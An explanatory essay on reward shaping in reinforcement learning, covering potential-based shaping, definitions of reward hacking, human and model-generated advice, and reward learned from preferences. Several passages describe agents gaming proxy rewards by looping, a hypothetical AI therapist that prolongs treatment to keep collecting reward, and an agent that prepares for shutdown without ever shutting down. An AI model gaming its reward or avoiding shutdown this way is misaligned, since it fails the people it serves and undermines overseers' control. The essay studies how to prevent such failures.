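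The potential may also depend on the agent's own learning. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) sets it to the agent's current estimate of each state's value, multiplied by a number η. The paper proves that if the values are stored in a table and η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), where γ is the discount factor, learning converges and the final Q-values rank the actions in each state correctly. The upper limit is about 0.05 at γ = 0.9 and never exceeds 1. In the paper's experiments on 40 Atari games, which used neural networks, the best setting overall was about 2, which sped up training but is outside the range the proof covers.

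Bahrpeyma is cautious about such methods for a more general reason. If the potential depends on the agent's estimates, the shaped reward for a step depends on those estimates as well as on the states and the action. A proof then has to treat the estimates as part of the state, and a result about that larger problem does not automatically apply to the original one.

### Same optimum, different results

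Müller and Kudenko show that learning speed can depend heavily on an agent's initial value estimates, which are irrelevant to the theorem. They tested an agent on a grid of 25 by 25 squares where only reaching the goal earned task reward, and gave it the ideal potential, which is the true value of every state. The best actions then have a shaped reward of 0 and all others a negative one, which should be easy to learn from. But when all the estimates started at 1, or all at −1, the agent had not converged after 100,000 steps. When they started at 0, it converged quickly but took much longer to become steady. Starting them 0.01 away from 0 solved that problem too.

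The reason lies in the agent's first few updates. If every estimate starts at 1, even the best action turns out worse than expected, so the agent has to try everything, possibly several times. If every estimate starts at −1, a poor action can turn out better than expected, and the agent repeats it without trying the others. In general, trying an action for the first time raises its estimate only if

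R + F > (1 − γ) × the starting estimate.

If the table starts with zeros and the task reward is −1 per step, F must therefore be above 1 before a step in the right direction looks good. Making the whole potential larger doesn't always solve this, because the step into the goal subtracts the previous state's full potential, which can make reaching the goal look bad. Müller and Kudenko instead shift the potential by the same amount in every state except those where episodes end. At γ = 0.95, lowering it by 20 adds 1 to the reward for every ordinary step, which cancels the −1.

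Experiments on standard control problems compared several shifts that, in theory, do not change the optimal policy. Each setting used a neural network and ten training runs. In Mountain Car, the agent has to rock a car back and forth to get it out of a valley, and receives a reward of -1 per step. Only the setting with no shift and the one that added 1 per step solved the task reliably, and the latter did best. In Cart Pole, the agent balances a pole on a cart and earns 1 per step. Shaping helped it learn faster when the shift lowered the reward per step or left it unchanged, but its performance was close to zero when the shift raised it.

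The grid experiments also exposed a conflict with time limits. Grześ showed that an episode that runs out of time must end with a potential of zero, so after a shift of −20, the last step before the cut-off earns about 20 extra. The agent's table has no entry for the time, so the agent credits the extra reward to the place where it was. In some runs it got stuck going back to that place. With a reward of −1 per step and the theoretically correct shift, runs either converged very quickly or not at all.

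Discounting can also make the shaping reward negative for small steps forward. If γ = 0.9 and the agent moves from a potential of 9 to one of 9.5, the shaping reward is 0.9 × 9.5 − 9 = −0.45. The potential would have to rise by more than 1 for the reward to be positive. Over a whole episode the penalties and rewards still cancel, but an agent that judges actions by the first rewards it receives may avoid the right one.

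Modern training systems add complications of their own. Many keep a replay buffer, a store of past steps that the agent learns from repeatedly. If the potential has changed since a step was stored, the designer has to decide which reward to attach to it. Suppose a step once went from a potential of 3 to one of 5, and both potentials have since doubled. At γ = 0.9 there are three candidates:

- The original reward is 4.5 − 3 = 1.5. It is what the agent received at the time, but the buffer then mixes rewards from many different potentials.
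- Updating both potentials gives 9 − 6 = 3. This is a valid shaping reward for the current potential, but the agent's learning target moves with every revision.
- Updating only the potential on arrival gives 9 − 3 = 6. The terms no longer cancel, and no version of the theorem applies.

Bahrpeyma found no controlled study comparing the ways of handling this. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* describes a method that recomputes stored rewards as its potential improves, and claims that the method preserves the optimal policy. Bahrpeyma could not tell from the published description whether the method updates both potentials or only one, and treats the claim as unverified.

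Many systems also normalise rewards, rescaling them during training to keep them at a manageable size. Bahrpeyma warns that this can alter the balance between the task reward and the shaping reward. Normalisation can also stop the shaping rewards from cancelling. If the system divides rewards by 1 when the agent arrives in B and by 2 when it leaves, the agent gains 2.7 and later loses only 1.5. Dividing all rewards by the same fixed number would have been harmless.

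### When the environment changes

Two reward functions can also agree completely in training and recommend different behaviour elsewhere. In the previous section, the cyclist left a paved road worth 5 for a gravel path with rewards of 8 and 0 once the path was dry nine times out of ten. A much smaller change in the weather is enough if the rewards are more extreme. This table gives the average reward for taking the gravel path:

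| Chance that the path is dry | 4 either way (task reward) | 8 if dry, 0 if muddy | 104 if dry, −96 if muddy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 51% | 4 | 4.08 | 6 |
| 90% | 4 | 7.2 | 84 |

In the first row, the paved road is optimal under all three reward functions, and each action has the same Q-value under all three. In the second row, gravel is already optimal under the last function. Gravel's average reward under that function is 4 plus 200 times the change in probability, where 200 is the gap between its two rewards. By choosing the gap, you can give gravel any average at 51%, and you can do the same for every other action whose odds have changed. Skalse and colleagues proved that redistribution can make any policy optimal in a new environment in this way.

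This is a worst case, because a tiny change in the odds does damage only if the gap between the rewards for different outcomes is enormous. Limiting the size of rewards therefore limits the harm. With a gap of 8, a change of one percentage point in the odds shifts the average reward by only 0.08. Rewards that depend only on the state and the action, and not on what happens next, cannot be redistributed among outcomes.

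The problem is most serious for systems that learn a reward by watching behaviour. A rational cyclist behaves identically under all three reward functions at 50%, so watching can't tell them apart. Skalse and Abate conclude that such data are too ambiguous to guarantee that a learned reward will work in a different environment. Asking people to compare individual rides would help, because the cyclist would be indifferent between dry and muddy rides under the first reward function and strongly prefer dry ones under the third. But comparing rides that are possible in training provides no information about events that can't happen there. If the path never floods in training, the learned reward for riding through a flood could be anything.

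A potential-based F doesn't create this problem, because it preserves the optimal policies whatever the transition probabilities are. But the trained agent may still transfer badly. The agent at the fork learned only the left path, so if somebody blocks that path after training, the agent has no useful estimate for the right one.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

So far the comparison has mostly been between optimal policies. Since training passes through many worse policies on the way, a designer might ask for more: whenever the agent improves on the training reward, it should never get worse at the task. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this into a definition. Take a task reward and a proxy, which is any reward used in its place, including R + F. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

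- π′ has a higher expected return than π under the proxy, and
- π′ has a lower expected return than π under the task reward.

If no such two policies exist, the pair is unhackable. The answer depends on the environment and on which policies the agent could adopt.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it scores cleaning just the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer the latter. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, is unhackable as long as the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. It sometimes scores a better result the same as a worse one, but it never scores the worse one higher.

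That changes once the robot can randomise its actions. Cleaning only the bedroom scores 1 on both the proxy and the task. Cleaning the kitchen for certain and the bedroom with probability 0.9 scores 0.9 on the proxy but 1.9 on the task, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

The same thing happens in every environment. Skalse, Howe and colleagues proved that over the set of all policies, including random ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy identically or one ranks all policies as equal. To compute a policy's expected return, we multiply how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted, by the reward for that action, and add up the results. If two rewards rank policies differently and neither ranks them all as equal, some small adjustment to a policy will raise one sum and lower the other. In the example, the adjusted policy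 did a little less in the bedroom and a lot more in the kitchen.

Considering only policies that score close to the best on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, doesn't help, because there is still room for small adjustments among them. If the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, unhackable proxies that differ from the task reward always exist, but most training methods adjust probabilities gradually instead of choosing from such a list.

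Together with Skalse and Abate's result on rankings, this means that the only nontrivial proxies that are unhackable over all policies in a given environment are those made from the task reward by potential-based shaping, positive scaling and redistribution over next states. The trivial exceptions are rewards under which all policies are equal. A change that preserves the optimal policy can still make the proxy hackable. The fine on B's small exit did so because it made looping forever rank above taking that exit.

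The definition is probably too strict to use as a requirement, as the paper that introduces it acknowledges. It counts any reversal, however small and however unlikely the agent is to come across it. It also treats both directions alike, so a proxy for washing dishes is hackable because solving climate change would score badly on it. The paper notes that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. Hackability shows only that things could go wrong. In an earlier study cited in the paper, optimising hand-built proxies led to reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings.

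*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking (2025)* uses a later, less demanding definition by Laidlaw and colleagues (2024). It starts from a reference policy and a proxy that correlates with the task reward under that policy. Hacking occurs if the best policy for the proxy does worse on the task than the reference policy, regardless of any reversals along the way.

### What "leaves the goal unchanged" can mean

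Adding a potential-based signal F to the reward R preserves the ranking of all policies in every environment with the same discount, provided that F has the right potential at the end of each episode and its revisions are correctly timed. If a signal only preserves the optimal policy in one environment, it may still change how the other policies rank there and which behaviour is best in other environments.

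Both are statements about reward functions. To find out whether the signal changed the agent's behaviour, the designer has to train several agents with it and several without it, then score them all on R alone. Bahrpeyma also recommends testing deliberately misleading signals and freezing the signal partway through training to see what difference its revisions make.

Such a test may find agents that earn the same task reward in different ways. For example, one may take the left path and another the right. These agents have the same goal in the theorem's sense. If the designer still prefers one of them, for instance because of the flowers, then R omits something the designer cares about, and the remedy is to add it to R.

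## How can advice speed up learning without becoming part of the goal?

A designer can turn advice about means, such as "go right here", into a reward for going right. Alternatively, the designer can leave the reward unchanged and let the advice influence which actions the agent tries.

Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* gives a small example of how the first approach can fail. An agent has to reach a goal on a grid as quickly as possible. The designer gives it a reward of 0 for each action that leads towards the goal and −1 for any other action. This works as long as the goal stays put and the designer is right about which actions lead there. Otherwise, the agent still scores best by following the designer's directions. A reward of −1 per step until arrival avoids the problem, because it depends only on how long the trip takes.

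Knox's rule is "Specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them." Designers often break it. In a review of 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, Knox and colleagues found that 13 added rewards for behaviour such as staying near the centre of the lane. They examined eight of the 13 closely, and none explicitly separated the added rewards from the true reward or used a recognised method for keeping the best policy unchanged.

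### Potentials for actions

The potentials discussed so far score states, but advice is usually about actions. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended potentials to pairs of a state and an action. The added reward becomes

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a),

where a′ is the action the agent takes in the next state. The terms cancel as before, but what remains now depends on the action:

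Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a).

A potential over states lowers every action in a state by the same amount, but here the advised action is lowered the most. In the A and B example, finishing from B has a Q-value of 10 and going back to A has one of 8.1. If the designer recommends finishing by setting Φ(B, finish) = 3 and every other potential to 0, finishing now has a Q′ of 7. Going back and finishing on the next visit still has a Q′ of 8.1, because the 2.7 the agent earns when it returns to B makes up for the 3 it loses at the end. An agent that picks the higher value will therefore turn back instead of finishing as the designer recommended.

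To solve this, the agent adds Φ back when it chooses, picking the action with the highest Q′(s, a) + Φ(s, a). In B, the sum is 7 + 3 = 10 for finishing and 8.1 for going back.

Adding Φ back also makes the advice work like a starting guess, as a potential over states does. Sarsa is a relative of Q-learning that updates each estimate using the action the agent takes next instead of the best one available. If a Sarsa learner keeps its estimates in a table, Q′ + Φ changes exactly as those estimates would if the learner trained on R alone and started the table at Φ(s, a).

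### Turning any advice into a potential

Potentials over actions are awkward to write. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an expert who wants to encourage one action in one state. She sets its potential to 1 and all others to 0. Without a discount, the agent receives 0 − 1 = −1 for taking the recommended action. To get the positive reward she intended, she would also have to set potentials for whatever the agent can do next, which requires knowing where each action leads.

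Harutyunyan and colleagues wanted the expert to be able to write down any reward E, such as +1 for going right, and have the algorithm find a potential that produces it. Their method, dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA), has the agent learn two tables at once. One holds its Q-values, which it learns from R + F. The other holds Φ, which it learns in the same way from −E. Once Φ has settled, it satisfies, on average,

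Φ(s, a) = −E(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′).

Rearranging gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = E(s, a). The left side is the shaping reward, so on average the agent receives the reward the expert specified, in potential-based form.

The first results looked good. On a 20-by-20 grid, the expert rewarded moves right and down, towards the goal. An agent that received this advice as a plain bonus got worse over time because it found a loop, like the circling bicycle. The DPBA agent learned considerably faster than one without advice. In a cart-pole task with a maximum of 10,000 steps, the DPBA agent averaged 9,982 steps at the end of training, against 5,115 without advice.

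But an arbitrary reward can change the best policy, so a method that reproduces that reward exactly should be able to change it too. In the A and B example, suppose the expert gives 3 for each step from A to B. For an agent that loops forever, Φ settles at about −15.79 for that step and −14.21 for the step back. The reward is then 0.9 × (−14.21) + 15.79 = 3 for the step to B and 0.9 × (−15.79) + 14.21 = 0 for the step back, the same as under the plain bonus. From B, looping is worth 14.21, more than the 10 from finishing.

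Adding Φ back would fix this, because looping would then be worth 14.21 − 14.21 = 0, while finishing, where Φ is 0, would still be worth 10. The 2015 proof also adds the potential back, but it uses the potential at the start of training, Φ₀. If the designer starts Φ at zero, there is apparently nothing to add, and the agent can choose by Q′ alone.

Behboudian and colleagues found the mistake. The 2015 proof adds up the shaping rewards from the first step of training, so the term left over is −Φ₀. But the agent has to make choices throughout training. For a choice at time t, the sum has to start at t:

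[γΦₜ₊₁ − Φₜ] + γ[γΦₜ₊₂ − Φₜ₊₁] + γ²[γΦₜ₊₃ − Φₜ₊₂] + … = −Φₜ(s, a).

The agent should therefore add back the current potential, which is no longer zero once the agent has learned from the advice. The 2015 formula is correct only for the first state and action the agent visits. This mistake would not have mattered if the potentials had depended only on states.

The experiments in the 2015 paper used only good advice. Behboudian and colleagues later tested bad advice on a 2-by-2 grid. The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal within 100 steps, while a bad expert gave it a reward of 1 for every move away from the goal. The discount factor was 0.3. Over 50 runs, the DPBA agent did not converge to the optimal policy. Raising the initial rate of random actions from 10% to 30% or 50% didn't help. The agent did find the optimal policy when it added the current potential back.

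When the expert rewarded moves towards the goal, however, the corrected agent learned more slowly than one with no advice. Positive advice makes Φ increasingly negative. The correction adds the latest Φ to the agent's estimates, which still reflect shaping rewards based on earlier, less negative potentials. Suppose the advice has raised the estimate for going right by 1, while Φ for going right has fallen to −3. The sum is −2, so going right looks worse than an action at 0 that the expert never recommended.

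A deeper reason to expect little benefit may be that the correction works by removing the advice from the agent's choices. Once Φ has settled, the agent's Q′ contains the total advice it expects to receive, and adding Φ subtracts that same total. Any speed-up therefore has to come before Φ settles, when the mismatch works against good advice.

### Steering the choice of action instead

Behboudian and colleagues' alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), is the method mentioned earlier that fades advice out during training. The agent learns its Q-values from R only. It also learns Φ from the negative of the advice, as in DPBA, but uses it only when choosing what to do. It picks the action with the highest

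Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a).

The minus sign turns Φ back into a positive score for actions that lead to a lot of advised behaviour. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode, where C is a number the designer chooses. After C episodes, ξ is zero and the advice no longer directly affects the agent's choices.

Suppose an agent in B has already learned that finishing is worth 10 and going back 8.1, but bad advice gives going back a score of 3. At ξ = 1 the agent goes back, because 8.1 + 3 is more than 10. It starts finishing once ξ drops below about 0.63, which takes 19 episodes with C = 50 and two with C = 5.

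On the 2 by 2 grid, the PIES agent found the optimal policy despite the bad expert. With the good expert, it learned slightly faster than ordinary Sarsa. The gain was larger on the 20 by 20 grid and in cart-pole, where good advice helped the agent learn faster than both ordinary Sarsa and the corrected version of DPBA. These results are averages over 50 and 30 runs, respectively. Behboudian and colleagues didn't test bad advice on the two larger tasks.

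They also chose C to suit the advice, using 50 for the good expert and 5 for the bad one on the small grid. A designer can't do this without knowing how good the advice is. A large C wastes training time if the advice is bad, while a small C discards good advice early. The final policy should be optimal either way, provided the agent explores enough after ξ reaches zero to correct its estimates of actions the advice discouraged.

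Starting guesses in the Q-table don't need a schedule for reducing the advice, because each guess fades as the agent tries that action. PIES reduces the advice everywhere at the same rate, including in states the agent hasn't visited yet. But with PIES, the expert can state the advice as a simple reward for certain actions, without estimating each action's return.

### What does a trainer mean by "good"?

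People often give advice by reacting to what an agent has just done. If the agent treats their praise as reward to accumulate, it may find ways to collect praise without doing the task. Three well-known methods avoid this by treating praise as a comment on the action, but each interprets that comment differently.

| Method | What "good" means | What the agent does with it |
|---|---|---|
| TAMER | This action is good, taking its long-term effects into account | Predicts the feedback for each action and picks the highest |
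| Policy shaping | This is probably the right action here | Becomes more confident that the action is right |
| COACH | This action is better than what you usually do | Makes the action more likely |

In *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), the agent learns a model of the trainer's feedback and chooses the action with the highest predicted score. It considers only the next piece of feedback, which amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0. Knox and Stone reasoned that the trainer has already considered an action's consequences, so adding up future feedback would count them twice. In Tetris, agents trained this way cleared an average of more than 50 lines by their third game, which they estimated was about ten times faster learning than that of the best agents without a trainer.

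Policy shaping treats each of a trainer's reactions as uncertain evidence about which action is right. Suppose the trainer is right 80% of the time and the agent initially gives an action a 50% chance of being right. One "good" raises that chance to 80%, and a second raises it to about 94% if the trainer's errors are independent. More praise can bring the agent closer to certainty but never makes the action worth more, so the agent gains nothing by repeating a loop of actions to collect praise.

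MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, argued that both methods overlook how people's feedback depends on the learner's earlier behaviour. They asked people online to train a virtual dog to walk to a target without crossing certain squares. For the first two rounds, the dog behaved badly, acceptably or well, depending on the group. In the third round, every dog took the same acceptable but roundabout path. On a scale from −50 to 50, people whose dog had behaved badly gave the first step of that path an average of 9.8. The average was −18.3 among people whose dog had behaved acceptably and −10.8 among those whose dog had behaved well.

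The same action can earn praise or blame depending on what the learner did before. MacGlashan and colleagues model feedback as the action's advantage, which is its Q-value minus the average Q-value of the actions the agent currently takes in that state. Suppose three actions have Q-values of 2, 5 and 8. While the agent nearly always takes the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of about 3, and the trainer praises it. If the agent switches to the middle action, its advantage falls to 0 and the praise stops. Once the agent has learned the best action, the middle one has an advantage of −3, and the trainer discourages it.

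The experiment supports this model only in part. When a dog had already been taking the acceptable path, another step along it should have had an advantage of about zero, but people scored it at −18.3. They may have been comparing the dog's behaviour with what they wanted it to do as well as with what it had done before.

COACH, the resulting algorithm, adjusts the agent's policy using the trainer's feedback directly in place of an estimated advantage. The average advantage of the actions an agent currently takes is always zero, so the agent can't accumulate praise by repeating what it already does. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) uses this fact to prove that a variant of COACH converges when the feedback is an advantage. By contrast, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) adapts the method to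 neural networks with feedback of only −1, 0 or 1, which indicates which way to adjust the policy but not how far.

Misinterpreting a trainer's feedback can undo what an agent has learned. Trainers tend to give less feedback as a learner improves. COACH handles this well because it treats feedback as an advantage, and an advantage of zero leaves the policy unchanged. TAMER treats feedback as a fixed score for the action, so less praise counts as a lower score. In a study with a small wheeled robot, MacGlashan and colleagues describe a case where this made a TAMER agent unlearn a behaviour.

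In their basic forms, TAMER and COACH have no task reward to check the trainer against. If a trainer consistently recommends the wrong action, the agent learns it and nothing corrects the mistake, whereas a PIES agent eventually follows R alone. *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) studies agents that learn first from a trainer and then from a task reward, which gives them a way to recover from bad advice.

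### Advice from language and vision models

Trainers' time is expensive, so researchers now ask AI models for advice. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* describes a method that uses a vision-language model's judgements only to build a potential. The model, which can process both pictures and text, is given two images of a robot's surroundings and a short description of the goal, and picks the image that is closer to the goal. From many such choices, the program learns a score for each state, which it uses as the potential. It limits the score to between 0 and 0.9 so that it stays below the reward of 1 for reaching the goal.

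The models were small enough to run on a single graphics card, and their judgements were poor. Across seven simulated tasks, such as pressing a button or opening a microwave, they picked the right image between 48% and 75% of the time. Always picking the first image would have scored 49.5%. On four of the tasks, the model chose the second image at least 80% of the time.

Even so, agents with these potentials learned faster than agents with only the task reward. The paper also tested RL-VLM-F, an existing method that learns a score from a model's choices in a similar way but uses it directly as a reward. Combined with the task reward, this method did about as well as the potentials on two of five tasks but interfered with learning a good policy on the other three. On two further tasks, where the model was no better than chance, the potentials helped slightly, while adding the direct reward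 led to lower returns than the task reward alone.

The harshest test replaced the model with a program that gave the wrong answer every time. Over 20 runs of a door-opening task, agents with this potential tended to lag behind at first but, as the theory predicts for a potential, still learned the task. They also ended up ahead of agents with no shaping, and the paper suggests that even a misleading potential may have made them explore more. Clear gains from the labels themselves began at about 60% accuracy. The agent still has to find the goal, though, and in the more complex kitchen tasks it did so more slowly and less reliably.

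Language models can also write the added reward themselves, as computer code, with no potential behind it. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* tested this mainly with Claude Haiku 4.5 on small grid puzzles. The model wrote a reward function from a description of the task. In a second version, it could revise its code up to three times after short trial runs. These are the average success rates over ten runs:

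| Puzzle | Task reward only | First draft | After revision | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a key, open a door, reach the goal | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Find the way through a locked corridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Cross a gap in a field of lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Find the goal in one of four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The added rewards helped a great deal on the first two puzzles, where the task reward alone rarely led to success. On the last two, agents did better without them. One draft for the key-and-door puzzle gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, so fifty steps earned 1 wherever they led. The agent learned to walk in circles and solved the puzzle only about 5% of the time. Other drafts used the wrong numbers for the agent's actions.

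To catch the circling problem, the program raised a warning if the average reward in a trial run was above 0.5 but the success rate was below 20%. This check requires recording success separately from the added reward, which Knox recommends for the same reason. The check also produced false alarms, and turning it off in a small rerun with three runs per setting raised success on the corridor puzzle from 71% to 100%.

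It is less clear how much the revisions themselves contributed. Only the revised version's instructions included a list of common mistakes. When the researchers gave both versions the same instructions and tested three language models on two puzzles, none of the six differences was statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

A designer could combine the two approaches by having the language model write the potential function Φ and the training program calculate γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). If Φ is zero at the end of each episode, even a badly written Φ could not make walking in circles better than solving the puzzle.

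## What goes wrong when means are rewarded as ends?

Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning advises designers to use reward to tell an agent what to achieve, not how to achieve it. They warn that an agent rewarded for subgoals might find a way to reach them without reaching the real goal. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) uses a chess example in which a win earns a reward of 1, a loss earns −1 and every other position earns 0. Protecting the queen earns nothing, because the player cares about the queen only as a way to win.

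A designer who knows that queens are useful can still give the agent this knowledge. Sutton and Barto recommend building it into the agent's initial policy or initial value estimates, and Wiewiora showed that potential-based shaping has the same effect as better initial estimates.

Many designers reward the means directly instead. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), the review mentioned earlier, gives examples. One reward function penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. Another rewarded staying near the centre of the track, and the researchers wrote that this was one reason their cars did not take the best line.

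A penalty for using fuel can also discourage a useful manoeuvre, such as speeding up to avoid a collision. But the owner wants to save fuel, so the designer can set the penalty at what the fuel is worth, and avoiding the collision will easily outweigh it. The designer has no such figure for staying in the centre of the lane, because nobody wants that for its own sake.

### A small reward for getting halfway

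Rewarding means can do more harm than you might expect. Marklund and colleagues built a small example in which an agent earns reward for being in states that people think are promising, yet does the task as badly as possible rather than roughly as those people would.

The example has three states and never ends. In the waiting state, the agent earns 0, and each attempt to move on succeeds with a small probability ε. Success takes it to the halfway state, where it earns −1 per step and can stay or move on to the goal. The goal gives a large reward M and sends the agent back to the waiting state. Marklund and colleagues compare policies by average reward per step, without discounting.

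Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always tries to move on waits 100 steps on average, then spends one step in the halfway state and one at the goal. It earns 99 every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step, which is the highest average any policy can achieve. An agent that goes to the halfway state and stays there earns −1 per step, the lowest possible average.

Suppose the designer tries to encourage the agent by raising the reward in the halfway state from −1 to 5. Always moving on earns 105 every 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, while staying halfway earns 5 per step. Staying halfway is therefore the best policy under the proxy reward, even though it is the worst for the task. A condition in Marklund and colleagues' proofs implies that any reward above about 0.99 in the halfway state has this effect.

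Such a small reward is enough because the agent can spend nearly all of its steps in the halfway state but at most about 1% of them at the goal. A reward of 1 in the halfway state can therefore add up to as much as a reward of 100 at the goal.

### Mixing reward with value

The designer's mistake was to give the halfway state some reward because it is valuable. To measure value in a task with no end and no discount, Marklund and colleagues add up how far future rewards lie above or below the best achievable average reward, which here is 0.97. If we set the waiting state's value to 0, the halfway state's value is about 97.06 and the goal's is 99.03. The halfway state is almost as valuable as the goal, despite its reward of −1, because the agent is certain to reach the goal on the next step.

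A proxy r̂ conflates reward and value if there are numbers c > 0, k and β such that, in every state,

c r̂ + k = (1 − β) r + βV.

Here r is the task reward, V is the value, and β, which is above 0 and at most 1, is the degree of conflation. The constants c and k scale and shift the proxy, which does not change how it ranks policies in a task without an end. At β = 0.06, with c = 1 and k = 0, the proxy gives about 4.9 in the halfway state and 99.9 at the goal, so the designer's reward of 5 corresponds to roughly 6% conflation. In this example, the best policy switches to staying in the halfway state when conflation reaches just over 2%. When ε is small and M is large, this threshold is roughly ε + 1/M.

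The main theorem of Marklund and colleagues covers the three-state example for all values of M and ε. For any minimum degree of conflation, however small, if M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that is best for the proxy earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

The theorem means that no degree of conflation is safe for every M and ε, but once M and ε are fixed, a sufficiently small degree is harmless. At M = 100 and ε = 0.01, for example, the agent could tolerate 1%. The proof also uses larger numbers than necessary. For 6% conflation, it uses M above 2,500, although 100 is enough when ε is 0.01.

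### Which environments are sensitive?

Marklund and colleagues name two properties that make an environment sensitive to conflation. One is that the agent cannot often visit the states with high reward. If ε were 0.5, a full circuit would take only four steps on average. Under the designer's proxy, the agent would then earn 26.25 per step by moving on and only 5 by staying halfway, so it would have no incentive to stay.

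The other property is that the agent can often visit a state that has a high value but a reward well below average. If the agent could not stay in the halfway state, it would collect the 5 only once per circuit and go on to the goal as before. If it could stay but the task reward there were 0.9 instead of −1, staying would lose only about 0.09 per step compared with the best policy.

Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to occur in many environments with both properties, but they prove it only for this example. They also think their definition is too strict for real systems, because a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

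The most realistic illustration is a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists often ask a patient to resist a compulsion, such as washing their hands, for a minute at first, then for longer. If the AI is rewarded for each short success as an end in itself, it can keep collecting reward by setting one-minute exercises forever, whereas a cured patient would leave and provide no more.

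Rewarding means as ends could also lead an agent to avoid shutdown, even when its user's final goal is for it to switch itself off. Steps towards shutdown are then valuable as means, and a reward that conflates means with ends gives the agent something for each step. The agent can collect this reward only while it is running, so it may do best by always preparing to shut down and never doing so. This differs from the usual worry, which is that an agent will avoid being switched off because it needs to keep running to achieve some other goal.

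### The same numbers as a potential

The true value of every state is the best possible potential, but the same numbers are ruinous as a plain bonus. This table gives the average reward per step in the three-state example:

| Training reward | Always move on | Stay halfway |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 0.97 | −1 |
| Task reward, with 5 in the halfway state | 1.03 | 5 |
| Task reward plus the value of the current state | 2.89 | 96.06 |
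| Task reward plus the change in value | 0.97 | −1 |

In the last row, the agent gains 97.06 when it reaches the halfway state and 1.97 when it reaches the goal, then loses 99.03 when it returns to the waiting state, so these rewards add up to 0 on every circuit. An agent that stays halfway gains nothing from the potential, because the potential doesn't change. Over a long run, these rewards add up to at most about 99, which is negligible when averaged over millions of steps.

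As in the A and B example, the mistake shows up immediately. Each correct step now earns 0.97 on average, including steps in the waiting state, where the agent has a 1% chance of gaining 97.06. Staying halfway still earns −1.

### How a learned reward picks up value

The designer in the example wrote the proxy by hand, but the same mistake can happen when a program learns a reward from people. In a common method, a person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one. The method assumes that the person adds up the rewards in each clip and usually picks the higher total. If the first clip's total is higher by d, the assumed chance of picking it is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), which is 50% when d is 0 and about 88% when d is 2.

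Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, give an example of why this is a poor model of people. They compare two clips, each two steps long, from a task with a reward of −1 per step. In the first, the agent takes the best route. In the second, its moves lower the best total reward it can get over the whole task by 4. The reward within each clip is −2, so the model predicts that people will choose each clip equally often, although most people would surely pick the first.

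In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) propose that people also consider what is likely to happen next. In their model, a person scores a clip by the rewards in it plus the value of the state where it ends.

Suppose such a person compares one-step clips from the three-state example. From the waiting state, they always prefer reaching the halfway state to waiting, because the values differ by 97.06. From the halfway state, they prefer reaching the goal to staying there, but only about 88% of the time, because the values differ by 1.97. A program that treats these choices as comparisons of reward will set the halfway state's reward 97.06 above the waiting state's, and the goal's reward only 1.97 above the halfway state's.

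Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If people compare single steps from the same state, the comparisons link all the states, and there is unlimited data, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant, which is complete conflation (β = 1). In the three-state example, staying halfway then earns a learned reward of 97.06 per step, and moving on earns about 1.92. At ε = 0.01, the learned reward produces the worst policy whenever M is above about 1.01.

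The person knows the true values and has chosen sensibly, and more data would only make the program more confident. Longer clips help because actual rewards make up more of each score, but Marklund and colleagues expect the result to remain a mixture of reward and value.

### Scoring actions instead of states

Knox and colleagues model people's judgments in almost the same way as Marklund and Van Roy but reach a milder conclusion. In Knox's model, people judge a clip by its regret, which is how much the agent lost compared with acting as well as possible. When each action has only one possible result, a clip's regret equals the value of its first state minus its score in Marklund and Van Roy's model, so both models predict the same choices between clips that start in the same state.

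The difference is that Knox and colleagues let the learned reward depend on the action as well as the state. The program then learns the optimal advantage, which is the Q of an action minus the Q of the best action in that state. In the three-state example, the optimal advantage is 0 for moving on from the halfway state and −1.97 for staying there, so an agent rewarded with these numbers gains nothing by staying.

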